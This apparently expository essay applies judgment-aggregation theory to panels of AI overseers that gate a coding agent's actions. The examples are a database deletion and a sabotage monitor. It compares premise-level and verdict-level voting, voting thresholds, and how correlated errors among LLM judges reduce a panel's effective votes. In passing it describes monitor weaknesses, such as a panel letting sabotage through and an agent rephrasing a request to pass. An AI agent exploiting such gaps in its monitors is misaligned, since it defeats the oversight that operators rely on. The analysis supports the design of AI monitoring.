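The last option for the database rule is to answer yes to a question only if every judge does, and no otherwise. When unanimity is required, voting on the premises always gives the same result as voting on the verdict, so the panel's answers are complete and consistent. The judges also count equally.

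*Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) gives a logically equivalent form of this rule as the only threshold rule that works. For the database rule, this can be shown directly. When every judge accepts "reversible", each judge's verdict matches its answer on "authorised". The panel must then treat "authorised" and "approve" alike, so they need the same threshold, and by the same reasoning so do "reversible" and "approve". Call this threshold *m*. It must equal *n*, because if it were smaller, one set of *m* judges could accept "authorised" and a different set of *m* could accept "reversible". Fewer than *m* judges would accept both, so the panel would reject the deletion after accepting both premises.

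Dietrich and List regard the rule as questionable. In their example, a government decides whether another country has weapons of mass destruction and whether to act against it. Under the only consistent thresholds, the government accepts that the weapons exist only if all its members do, but accepts the case for action if even one member does.

The drawback of requiring a unanimous yes from a panel of overseers depends on what the yes does. When a yes permits a deletion, any judge can block it. If each of nine judges wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate deletions, and their errors are independent, the panel wrongly rejects about 37% of them. When a yes blocks sabotage, one judge's mistaken no lets the sabotage through.

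### The same problem with numbers

Overseers may give estimates instead of yes/no answers, but Dietrich and List (2026) show in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that this doesn't remove the problem. In their example, three experts forecast a country's GDP per worker, number of workers and GDP. Each expert's GDP forecast is the product of their other two forecasts.

| | GDP per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) | Product of the first two (billion euros) |
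|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 | 3,090 |

Neither taking medians nor taking averages keeps the forecasts consistent. The median forecast of GDP is 144 billion euros higher than the median forecasts of its two components imply, and the average forecast of GDP is 74 billion euros lower than the average forecasts of the components imply. Overseers would face the same problem if they estimated the probability of an accident, the damage it would do, and the expected loss, which is the product of the first two.

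Dietrich and List's first theorem generalises the example to every agenda with a minimal contradiction among three or more answers, whether the answers are numbers or yes and no. As before, the rule must work for any consistent judgments, produce consistent answers, count judges equally and settle each question using only the answers to that question. It must also meet two further conditions.

- If the panel splits into two camps, each with its own full set of answers, the rule does not favour either set because of its content. Dietrich and List call this pairwise neutrality.
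- If a judge switches to the panel's own answers, the panel's answers do not change. This is reinforcement monotonicity.

No rule meets all six conditions. Taking the median on each question meets all of them except consistency. Averaging also violates reinforcement monotonicity. If half the judges estimate 10 and the other half 20, the average is 15, but it moves if one judge changes its estimate to 15. Letting any judge veto a yes meets every condition except pairwise neutrality, since a camp that answers no to everything beats a camp that answers yes to everything, however small the first camp is.

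Dietrich and List think that question-by-question aggregation and reinforcement monotonicity are the easiest conditions to dispute. A panel has no obvious reason to ignore its members' forecasts of productivity and employment when it estimates GDP. It could multiply the median forecasts of the two, which gives 2,756 billion euros. This method is the numerical equivalent of premise-level voting. But a rule that violates either condition can reward judges for misreporting their estimates, which is a separate justification for both conditions.

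### Panels whose judges line up

Majority voting produces contradictions only for some combinations of answers, so one solution is to rely on panels that avoid them. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, identified a sufficient condition for this, called unidimensional alignment. It holds when the judges can be lined up so that, on every question, all who answer yes stand on one side and all who answer no stand on the other.

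Suppose five judges differ only in how much evidence they demand. The two most lenient accept both premises, the next two accept "authorised" but not "reversible", and the strictest accepts neither. The majority accepts "authorised" by four to one, rejects "reversible" by three to two, and rejects the deletion by three to two. These are also the middle judge's answers. When an odd number of judges can be ordered this way, the middle judge is in the majority on every question, so the panel's answers are as consistent as the middle judge's.

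The three judges in the database example cannot line up, because each is alone on one question. Judge 3 alone answers "not authorised", judge 2 alone answers "not reversible", and judge 1 alone approves. A judge who is alone on a question has to stand at an end of the line, and only two of the three can do that.

Majority voting also stays consistent under a weaker condition described in List's review, in which every minimal contradiction contains two propositions that no judge accepts together. A panel applying the database rule meets this condition if no judge would approve the deletion, if no judge objects only to its authorisation, or if no judge objects only to its reversibility.

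An operator could try to build an aligned panel by giving one model strict, moderate and lenient instructions. But when judges line up in the same order, the panel's answers are always those of the middle judge, so the more reliably they line up, the less the panel adds. List and Pettit also mention discussion as a way to bring judgments closer together, but note doubts about whether it does. For AI judges, discussion could also make their errors less independent. A panel that controls an agent can't choose which disagreements it faces, so it would still need a procedure for judges who don't line up.

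### Leaving questions undecided

The panel can also require at least *m* of the *n* judges to agree on an answer before accepting it, and otherwise leave the question open. If *m* is high enough, the panel never contradicts itself.

Counting refusals shows how high it has to be. Take a minimal contradiction of *z* propositions and suppose the panel accepts all of them. Each proposition has at least *m* supporters, so at most *n* − *m* judges refuse it, which makes at most *z*(*n* − *m*) refusals in total. But no consistent judge accepts the whole set, so each judge refuses at least one proposition, which makes at least *n* refusals. A contradiction is therefore possible only if *z*(*n* − *m*) ≥ *n*. Rearranging this gives the condition that rules it out:

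*m* > *n* − *n*/*z*

Here *z* is the size of the largest minimal contradiction on the agenda, because larger contradictions need higher thresholds. Dietrich and List also prove the converse. If *m* is any lower, the judges can each refuse one proposition in that contradiction so that no proposition has more than *n* − *m* refusals. Each proposition then has at least *m* votes, so the panel accepts the whole contradiction.

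For the database rule, *z* is 3, so *m* must be more than two thirds of *n*, which means all three judges on a panel of three or at least seven on a panel of nine. If the company approves only when *k* separate conditions all hold, the largest minimal contradiction consists of the *k* conditions and "reject", so *z* = *k* + 1.

| Conditions in the rule | *z* | Votes needed from 3 judges | From 5 judges | From 9 judges |
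|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

The drawback is that the panel can leave questions undecided. In the database example, no answer has three votes, so the panel would leave all three questions open. The clinical-trial panel described earlier gives an idea of how often this might happen. Its five judges were unanimous in 80.8% of cases. For a trial with four or more requirements, consistency would take all five votes, so the panel would have left about a fifth of its verdicts open.

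A company can escalate such cases to a person. List and Pettit consider a similar arrangement, in which one member of a group can decide matters only when the group's votes conflict. The members lose their equal say only in the cases where equal voting produces a conflict.

A panel with a high threshold can also fail to accept what follows from its own answers. Suppose two of nine judges reject only "authorised" and two others reject only "reversible". Both premises pass with seven votes, but "approve" has five votes and "reject" has four, so the verdict stays open. The company can infer "approve" from the two premises, and List and Pettit show that adding such inferences never creates a contradiction. But the verdict then no longer depends on the votes about it, so the company has given up question-by-question voting.

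If a panel applies the same rule to each question separately and accepts everything that follows from its answers, then for an agenda like the database one, the rule must be what List calls an oligarchy. In an oligarchy, certain judges each have a veto, and the panel accepts exactly what all of them accept. If judges count equally, every judge must have a veto, so the panel decides only the questions on which it is unanimous.

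### What premise-level voting gives up

Premise-level voting avoids contradictions and leaves no questions open if the premises are logically independent. It violates the condition of question-by-question aggregation because the panel's verdict depends on the judges' answers about the premises, not on their individual verdicts. Other rules also violate this condition, for instance by choosing the consistent set of answers closest to the judges' own.

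List and Pettit call this the priority strategy, because some propositions take priority over others. They point out that logic doesn't determine which ones. A panel that was surer of its verdict than of its premises could start from "authorised" and "reject" and infer "not reversible". Giving priority to the premises is more natural for overseers, since under the company's policy the verdict follows from facts about the action. But another drawback of premise-level voting is that, with three conditions, the panel can approve an action that every judge rejects, as in the earlier maintenance window example.

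| | Authorised? | Reversible? | Inside the window? | Judge's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Reject |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Reject (3 to 0) |

List and Pettit's original version of the workplace safety example has a third condition, that the loss of pay is bearable, and each employee denies a different condition.

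The approval may be right, since each objection comes from one judge and the other two disagree with it. But a company would find it hard to explain why it let an agent do something that all its overseers wanted to stop. This cannot happen with only two conditions, because at least one judge must then accept both, as shown earlier.

Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, study this conflict in general. They require question-by-question voting only on the premises, which leaves the panel free to derive its verdict. They also require the panel to adopt any answer all the judges share, including a verdict. In the table above, majority voting on the premises violates this requirement.

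Under their main theorem, one judge must dictate the panel's answers on the premises. The theorem applies only if chains of inference connect all the premises and their opposites, which is not the case when approval simply requires every condition to hold. However, a variant of the theorem covers such rules when they have three or more conditions. If the panel respects unanimous answers and applies the same question-by-question rule to every premise and its opposite, one judge must again dictate the answers on the premises. The variant does not cover rules with two conditions, because it requires a minimal contradiction that contains at least three premises.

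Choosing different premises doesn't necessarily help. In one of Dietrich and Mongin's examples, a court votes on whether there was a contract, whether the defendant broke it and whether compensation is due, and then infers whether the legal doctrine holds. Majorities find that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, but not that compensation is due. The court must therefore conclude that the doctrine is false, although every judge accepts it.

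The variant for three or more conditions treats a premise and its opposite alike, so a company can escape it by making yes harder to reach than no. Suppose a condition passes only if at least *m* of *n* judges accept it, and otherwise fails. If all *n* judges reject an action under a rule with *k* conditions, each of them refuses at least one condition, so there are at least *n* refusals. If every condition nevertheless passes, there are at most *k*(*n* − *m*). The panel therefore never approves an action that all its judges reject if

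*m* > *n* − *n*/*k*

This is the earlier formula with the number of conditions in place of *z*. A simple majority is enough for two conditions, but three conditions require all three judges on a panel of three, or seven on a panel of nine. The threshold of seven gives the nine-judge panel a complete and consistent set of answers without letting any one judge dictate them. But the panel must then record "not reversible" even when six judges think the company could restore the table. Under a rule for blocking sabotage, the panel must let an action through even when six judges find it harmful.

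## How often do the two methods disagree, and which is right more often?

When a rule has two conditions and a panel has three judges, the two methods disagree only if the judges split as in the database example, with one accepting both premises and the other two each rejecting a different one. How often this happens depends on how likely the judges are to give each answer. Almost all the evidence is mathematical. It applies to any kind of panel but relies on assumed probabilities. Nobody seems to have measured how often the methods disagree on a panel of AI overseers.

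### How often the answers split

Each judge can accept both premises, either one alone or neither, so three judges can answer in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. Premise-level voting approves the deletion in 16 of them and verdict-level voting in 10. The six that only premise-level voting approves are cases of the paradox, one for each way of assigning its three roles to the three judges. If all 64 are equally likely, the methods disagree 6/64 or 9.4% of the time.

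The two methods disagree more often on larger panels. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, puts the rate at 21.6% for 11 judges and 24.9% for 31, with a limit of 25%. Each premise wins a majority half the time, so premise-level voting approves a quarter of the time on a panel of any odd size. Verdict-level voting approves only if more than half the judges accept both premises. On average only a quarter do, so on a large panel it almost never approves, and the two methods disagree about a quarter of the time.

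The assumption of equal likelihood is mainly a convenience. The published version of the paper, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (List, 2005), also considers the alternative that every way of dividing the panel among the four pairs is equally likely. Three judges can divide in 20 ways, and only one of these produces the paradox, so the rate falls to 5%. On very large panels it approaches 12.5%. The rates are lower because this alternative gives more weight to panels whose members mostly agree.

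List's figures show that small changes in the judges' tendencies can have large effects. The first column below gives the probabilities that a judge accepts both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither.

| Both / first only / second only / neither | 3 judges | 11 judges | 101 judges | 1,001 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 26 / 25 / 25 / 24% | 10% | 24% | 34% | 54% |
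| 24 / 27 / 25 / 24% | 10% | 21% | 24% | 19% |
| 49 / 20 / 20 / 11% | 12% | 36% | 58% | 74% |
| 51 / 20 / 20 / 9% | 12% | 34% | 42% | 26% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1% | 22% | 62% | over 99% | over 99% |

As a panel grows, the shares of judges giving each pair of answers settle close to these probabilities. If a judge has more than a 50% chance of accepting each premise but less than a 50% chance of accepting both, the paradox becomes almost certain. If any of these three inequalities is reversed, the probability of the paradox falls towards zero. So on huge panels, a 49% chance of accepting both premises leads to the opposite result from a 51% chance. That gap makes almost no difference on panels of three or 11, and a company is unlikely to run a panel of a thousand overseers. For small panels, it is more useful to know that the rate can range from close to zero to more than a fifth with three judges,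 and from close to zero to well over half with 11.

List assumes that all the judges have the same tendencies. Liu and Xia (2021) drop this assumption in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*. In their model, an adversary picks each judge's probabilities from a fixed set of options, and the judges then answer independently. They study the highest and lowest probabilities of the paradox that the adversary can produce. For a rule with two conditions and majority voting on large panels, each of these either shrinks exponentially as judges join or stays above some fixed level.

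In one of their examples, each judge has either a 64% or a 70% chance of accepting both premises, and the other three pairs of answers are equally likely. The paradox soon becomes negligible however the adversary mixes these judges. In another example, some judges are equally likely to give any of the four pairs, while others have a 32% chance of giving each pair except "neither", which has a 4% chance. The paradox then persists whatever the mixture.

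Liu and Xia also settle the borderline cases that List left open. For instance, the paradox persists if exactly half the judges are expected to accept both premises. Their theorem also covers other voting thresholds and decision rules, provided every combination of answers has some chance of occurring. In an intermediate case, the probability of the paradox falls in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* judges, but this happens only when the verdict depends on a single premise.

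Real data are scarce even for human panels. List mentions a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of a 1990 California referendum on three related environmental proposals. Two passed and one failed, yet fewer than 6% of the voters sampled had chosen that combination. This wasn't a doctrinal paradox, because no further decision depended on the three results. If a further decision had required exactly that combination, premise-level voting would have approved the decision, while a vote on the combination itself would presumably have failed.

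### Three judges who are right 70% of the time

A high rate of disagreement matters only if one method is right more often than the other. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz extended Condorcet's jury theorem to two premises to compare the methods, in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006) and a shorter paper, *Democracy and Argument*. In their model, each premise is true or false, and every judge has the same competence, meaning the probability of answering a premise correctly. One mistake doesn't make another more likely, whether by a different judge or on the other premise.

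Suppose three judges each have a competence of 0.7, and the deletion really is authorised and reversible. The probability that a majority gets a given premise right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Premise-level voting needs to get both right, which has probability 0.784² = 0.615. Under verdict-level voting, each judge reaches the right verdict with probability 0.7² = 0.49, since any mistake leads to a rejection. The panel's majority is then right with probability

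0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 = 0.485

This is slightly worse than a single judge would do, because a majority vote amplifies whatever tendency its members have, and these judges are more likely than not to reject a deletion they should approve.

If the deletion is authorised but not reversible, the panel should reject it, and more combinations of findings lead to the right verdict. Premise-level voting fails only if the majority is right about the authorisation and wrong about the backup, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.831. A single judge is right with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79, so verdict-level voting succeeds with probability 0.886. The same reasoning gives the figures for a deletion that meets neither condition.

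| Conditions that hold | Correct verdict | Premise-level voting is right | Verdict-level voting is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Approve | 0.615 | 0.485 |
| One | Reject | 0.831 | 0.886 |
| Neither | Reject | 0.953 | 0.977 |
| Average, if each condition holds half the time | | 0.807 | 0.809 |

The gap between the methods in each row is the probability of the paradox in that situation, which is about 13% when both conditions hold, 5.6% when one does and 2.4% when neither does. Premise-level voting approves whenever the paradox occurs, so it is right more often than verdict-level voting when approval is correct and less often when it isn't.

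The average assumes that the two conditions hold independently, so a quarter of requests meet both, half meet one and a quarter meet neither. The methods then have nearly identical accuracy but make different mistakes. The expected numbers per 1,000 requests are as follows.

| | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-level voting | 96 | 96 | 193 |
| Verdict-level voting | 63 | 129 | 191 |

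A company that switched from premise-level to verdict-level voting would prevent about 34 wrong deletions but block about 32 additional legitimate ones. It would still wrongly approve 63 deletions, so the weakness of its judges is a bigger problem than its choice of voting method.

### Why the totals are so close

The two methods disagree only when the three judges split in the paradoxical pattern, with two votes to one for "authorised" and two to one for "reversible". Because the judges are equally competent, one yes cancels the no on each condition, leaving a single yes. If half of all requests are authorised and half are reversible, a yes on either condition from a judge with competence 0.7 makes the probability of that condition 0.7. The probability that both hold is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Premise-level voting is right in 49% of these cases and verdict-level voting in 51%, which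 explains the near-tie.

This reasoning also shows when the tie breaks. Let *q* be the probability that a request meets a given condition and *p* the judges' competence. Approving a split request is the better bet if each condition, after the votes, has a probability above √0.5, or about 0.707. In terms of odds, this requires

*q*/(1 − *q*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) > 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41

If each condition holds for more than about 71% of requests, premise-level voting on a panel of three is right more often than verdict-level voting whenever the judges' competence exceeds one half. If each holds for only 20%, premise-level voting is right more often only when their competence exceeds about 0.91.

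Other things being equal, premise-level voting would thus be better for overseeing a coding agent that usually makes sensible requests, and verdict-level voting would be better for one that is under attack or has learned to submit doubtful requests. An operator who chose the method from records of ordinary use could pick the wrong one for the attacks and doubtful requests that the panel exists to catch.

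Bovens and Rabinowicz find the same pattern across panels of different sizes. Their example is a university department voting on whether a colleague deserves a permanent post, which requires good teaching and good research. Premise-level voting is more accurate over most of the range they examine. Verdict-level voting does better when voters are few and not very competent and few candidates meet the standards. It is better at rejecting unworthy candidates because a voter can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. For example, a voter who misjudges both the teaching and the research of somebody weak only in teaching will still reject them.

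### What happens on larger panels

The relative accuracy of the two methods changes quickly as judges are added. With 11 judges of competence 0.7, and each condition holding half the time, premise-level voting is right about 92% of the time and verdict-level voting about 86%.

The difference comes almost entirely from requests that deserve approval. *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) calculates how often a panel of 11 approves a request that meets both conditions, and how often it approves a request that meets only one.

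| Competence | Premise-level: approves, both hold | Premise-level: approves, one holds | Verdict-level: approves, both hold | Verdict-level: approves, one holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 57% | 19% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.70 | 85% | 7% | 47% | 1% |
| 0.75 | 93% | 3% | 66% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 98% | 1% | 83% | under 1% |
| 0.90 | over 99% | under 1% | 99% | under 1% |

At a competence of 0.7, verdict-level voting wrongly rejects more than half of all legitimate requests. More judges would make this worse, because each judge has only a 49% chance of reaching the right verdict on a legitimate request. The panel approves about 42% of these requests with 101 judges and 26% with 1,001. In contrast, the accuracy of premise-level voting approaches certainty as the panel grows, whatever the facts are, provided that competence on each premise exceeds 0.5.

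When both conditions hold, the accuracy of verdict-level voting approaches 100% as the panel grows only if each judge has more than a 50% chance of being right about both. If judges are equally competent on the two premises, their competence on each must exceed √0.5, or about 0.707. Below this, the panel's accuracy on such requests tends to zero. If competence differs between the premises, the product of the two values must exceed 0.5. Judges who are right 90% of the time about authorisation and 60% about backups just meet this threshold (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54), but judges who are right 80% and 60% of the time do not (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48).

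The requirement becomes stricter as the rule includes more conditions. List shows that with *k* equally difficult conditions, competence must exceed the *k*th root of 0.5.

| Conditions in the rule | Competence that verdict-level voting needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 0.794 |
| 5 | 0.871 |
| 10 | 0.933 |
| 45 | 0.985 |

The list in the last row is about as long as those in the harder part of Microsoft's Office benchmark. If that benchmark passed an answer only when it contained every assertion, judges would need to be right about each assertion more than 98.5% of the time for a large panel voting on the verdict to reliably pass a perfect answer.

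When at least one condition fails, both methods become almost certain to reach the right verdict as the panel grows, and verdict-level voting does so faster. Its weakness in large panels therefore appears only when every condition holds. Under a rule where either reason is enough, the weakness appears only when neither reason holds. Suppose neither ground for overturning the conviction in the 1986 criminal appeal is sound. Judges with a competence of 0.7 each have a 51% chance of wrongly accepting at least one ground, so a large enough court voting on the outcome would almost certainly overturn a sound conviction.

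A theorem by Dietrich and List implies that inconsistency disappears as the panel grows if judges answer independently and are competent on every question, including the verdict. It doesn't contradict these results, because judges who have a 49% chance of recognising a legitimate deletion don't meet that condition, even though they are right 70% of the time about each of its conditions. Dietrich and List call the theorem's assumptions very unrealistic.

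Competence above one half is enough for premise-level voting to succeed on large panels but isn't always necessary, because a panel can reach the right verdict from wrong premises (Miyashita 2021, *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice*). In the earlier example of two alarm scanners, a panel that was always wrong about each scanner would always be right about whether they agreed.

Making up for less competent judges also takes many more of them. By Alabert and Farré's figures, premise-level voting needs 95 judges at a competence of 0.6 to approve at least 95% of requests that meet both conditions, but only 23 at 0.7, nine at 0.8 and five at 0.9. Rejecting at least 95% of requests that meet only one condition takes somewhat fewer, from 65 judges at 0.6 to three at 0.9. They conclude that the quality of the voters matters much more than their number. This is even more true of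 AI judges, since the figures assume independent errors.

### Being right for the right reasons

A panel can be right to reject a deletion but wrong about why. Suppose nobody authorised the deletion, but the company has a backup. If the panel finds that the deletion was authorised but is irreversible, it is wrong on both points and still correctly rejects it. The agent might then make a second backup and ask again, and if the panel still believed the deletion was authorised, it would let it through.

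Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish reaching the correct verdict for the right reasons from reaching it for any reason. Premise-level voting reaches it for the right reasons if the majority on each premise is correct, while verdict-level voting does so if a majority of the judges are each correct about both premises.

By this standard, premise-level voting is always at least as good as verdict-level voting, for the same reason that it approves whenever verdict-level voting does. If a majority of judges are right about both premises, then a majority are right about each. The reverse doesn't hold, because the majorities on the two premises can consist of different judges. A panel of three can therefore get both premises right when only one of its members does.

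With three judges of competence 0.7, and each condition holding half the time, the results divide as follows.

| | Right for the right reasons | Right despite a mistake about a premise | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-level voting | 61.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Verdict-level voting | 48.5% | 32.4% | 19.1% |

The two methods are equally accurate overall, but in 40% of the cases where verdict-level voting reaches the correct decision, no majority is right about both premises. With premise-level voting, 24% of the correct decisions are based on mistaken premises.

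How much this matters depends on what happens after the vote. List suggests that people who care only about outcomes should count every correct decision, while courts and others who must give public reasons should count only those reached for the right reasons. Pettit takes the second view of democratic groups, because citizens can contest a decision more easily if they can see its grounds. Bovens and Rabinowicz, crediting the philosopher Peter Pagin, note that on some accounts a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable method. Where verdict-level voting is more reliable, it could then have the better claim to produce knowledge, even if the reasons behind its verdicts are often wrong.

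If the panel only allows or blocks requests and nobody reads its explanations, a correct decision is enough, even if the reasons behind it are wrong. The right reasons matter more if the agent uses the panel's answers to revise its request, an engineer uses them to look for faults, or a developer trains a model on them.

### Weighing wrong approvals against wrong rejections

Counting errors treats them all alike, but deleting a table that a company cannot restore is usually worse than making an agent ask again. Alabert and Farré let the two kinds of error carry different weights. They score a method by the penalty

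*w* × (rate of wrong approvals) + (1 − *w*) × (rate of wrong rejections)

where *w* is between 0 and 1, and a lower penalty is better. The rate of wrong rejections is the probability of rejecting a request that meets both conditions. For wrong approvals they use the worst case, a request that meets exactly one.

When wrong approvals and wrong rejections carry equal weight, premise-level voting has a lower penalty than verdict-level voting for every odd panel size from three upwards and every competence above one half. It approves more legitimate and illegitimate requests, but the increase is always larger for the legitimate ones. Its advantage is greater when wrong rejections carry more weight than wrong approvals.

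When wrong approvals are the worse error, the result depends on *w*. With three judges, premise-level voting is better as long as *w* is below the judges' competence. At a competence of 0.7, it raises the approval rate by 0.130 for requests that meet both conditions and by 0.056 for those that meet one. The first increase is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the second, so the extra approvals are worthwhile unless a wrong approval counts more than 2.3 times as heavily as a wrong rejection.

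Premise-level voting remains better at more unequal weights when the panel is larger. With 11 judges, it beats verdict-level voting up to a weight ratio of about 2.6 to 1 at a competence of 0.6, 11 to 1 at 0.75 and 64 to 1 at 0.9. Alabert and Farré also examine a compromise between the two methods, which does better than either near these limits.

It may seem odd that premise-level voting always wins at equal weights when the earlier example, which also counted errors equally, ended in a near-tie. The reason is that Alabert and Farré weigh error *rates*, whereas the example counted errors. In the example, twice as many requests met one condition as met both, so the same rate of wrong approvals produced twice as many mistakes. To apply their result, a company has to include how common each kind of request is. Leaving aside requests that meet neither condition,

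*w*/(1 − *w*) = (cost of a wrong approval ÷ cost of a wrong rejection) × (requests that meet one condition ÷ requests that meet both)

Suppose wrongly allowing a deletion is ten times as bad as wrongly blocking one, but 20 requests meet both conditions for every one that meets only one. The right-hand side is 10 × 1/20 = 0.5, so *w* is one third and premise-level voting is better, even though a wrong deletion is worse than a wrong block. If the two kinds of request were equally common, the right-hand side would be 10. With 11 judges, premise-level voting would still be slightly better at a competence of 0.75, but verdict-level voting would be clearly better at 0.6.

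For the sabotage monitor, a wrong yes is only a false alarm, so missing real sabotage is usually worse. If it is 50 times as bad, that favours premise-level voting, which blocks more actions. But deliberate sabotage may be rare. If the panel sees 1,000 actions that are harmful but accidental, or hostile but harmless, for each real case of sabotage, the ratio becomes 1/50 × 1,000 = 20. On a panel of three, that favours verdict-level voting unless the judges' competence exceeds about 0.95.

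### When a judge's answers depend on each other

The calculations so far assume that a judge who is wrong about one premise is no more likely to be wrong about the other. But a model that misreads which table the agent wants to delete could easily get both wrong. As List notes, if each judge is always either right about both premises or wrong about both, the paradox cannot occur, so the two methods always agree.

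Weaker links also narrow the gap when both conditions hold. Suppose each judge is still right about each premise 70% of the time, but is right about both 60% of the time, only the first 10%, only the second 10% and neither 20%. With three judges, premise-level voting is then right 68% of the time instead of 61.5%, and verdict-level voting 65% instead of 48.5%. But when only one condition holds, the same link makes disagreement slightly more common, at 7.2% instead of 5.6%. Alabert and Farré observe that such cases need extra data on how often a judge is right about the second premise after getting the first right, and after getting it wrong.

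The calculations also assume that judges apply the decision rule correctly to their own answers. Bovens and Rabinowicz raise the possibility that voters won't, for instance because they ignore teaching and look only at research. They leave open how much premise-level voting would gain, but it can be roughly estimated. Suppose each judge has a competence of 0.7 on each premise but, in a random 20% of cases, gives the opposite verdict from the one its answers imply. That rate is close to the error rate of the best models in the clinical-trial study described earlier. With three judges, and each premise true half the time, the accuracy of verdict-level voting falls from 81% to 71%, while premise-level voting stays at 81% if ordinary code applies the rule. This drop is far larger than the difference between the two methods when judges follow the rule perfectly.

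## What changes when AI judges share their mistakes?

The accuracy figures in the previous section assume that judges make mistakes independently. That assumption fails for language models, which often get the same cases wrong. A judge that repeats another's mistakes adds little to a panel, and all the judges can agree on a wrong verdict. Nearly all the measurements come from panels that classify text or grade answers, but one large study used approve-or-reject decisions like those a gate makes.

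### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers often express the loss from shared errors as an effective number of votes. Score each judge 1 on every case it gets wrong and 0 on every case it gets right. The correlation between two judges' scores is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. If *r* is the average correlation over all pairs of judges, then *k* judges are worth

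*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's score has variance *v*, the average score of *n* independent judges has variance *v*/*n*. For *k* correlated judges, the variance is (*v*/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), because each judge's score moves with those of the other *k* − 1. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives the formula. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so a panel with a correlation of 0.4 can never be worth more than 2.5 votes.

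Kohli applied the formula to nine AI judges, two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, the judges decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used 1,000 items from each of three datasets, and the correct answer to each item was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. On the main dataset *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other two datasets, the best judge was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

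Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error patterns as the real ones, but who erred independently on items of similar difficulty. Their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. The real judges were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. When all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. A company that requires unanimity before a deletion therefore gets much less protection than nine independent judges would give it.

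Some of these mistakes might be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the "correct" answer is just the one most people chose. But the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and only 1.99 on a separate test with fixed right answers. Asking the models to reason before answering made the problem worse, raising *r* to 0.456.

### Different models, similar mistakes

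Better judges can share more of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two answers was better. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.206, so the panel was worth 3.51 independent votes. A panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 and was worth only 1.41. Each of these three models was right 91–93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

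Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's study, the average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap was larger in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, where the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Even so, its 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used items from the same three sources as Kohli and a larger panel of 32 models, which were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes.

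Mixing strong and weak models does more to reduce the overlap in their errors. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six strong ones, which raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three strong models with 1.41 effective votes reached 93.3%. Effective votes measure how much independent evidence a panel supplies, not how often its majority is right. The *SynthAVE* panel had only 2.6 effective votes and beat every one of its members, while Kohli's panel had nearly as many and barely matched its best judge.

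The number of effective votes can even rise when the majority becomes less reliable. This happened in one experiment, where Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers so that a group of judges with a similar bias was often wrong together. The correlation among the panel's votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which implied a rise from 3.4 to 6.0 effective votes.

An operator can choose a better panel by testing whole panels than by ranking judges individually. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and one measure of its diversity by 25–56%. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth for individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower.

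### The error that more judges cannot remove

If judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a panel of them becomes almost infallible as it grows. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows that when judges share errors, the panel has a minimum error rate that adding more judges cannot reduce.

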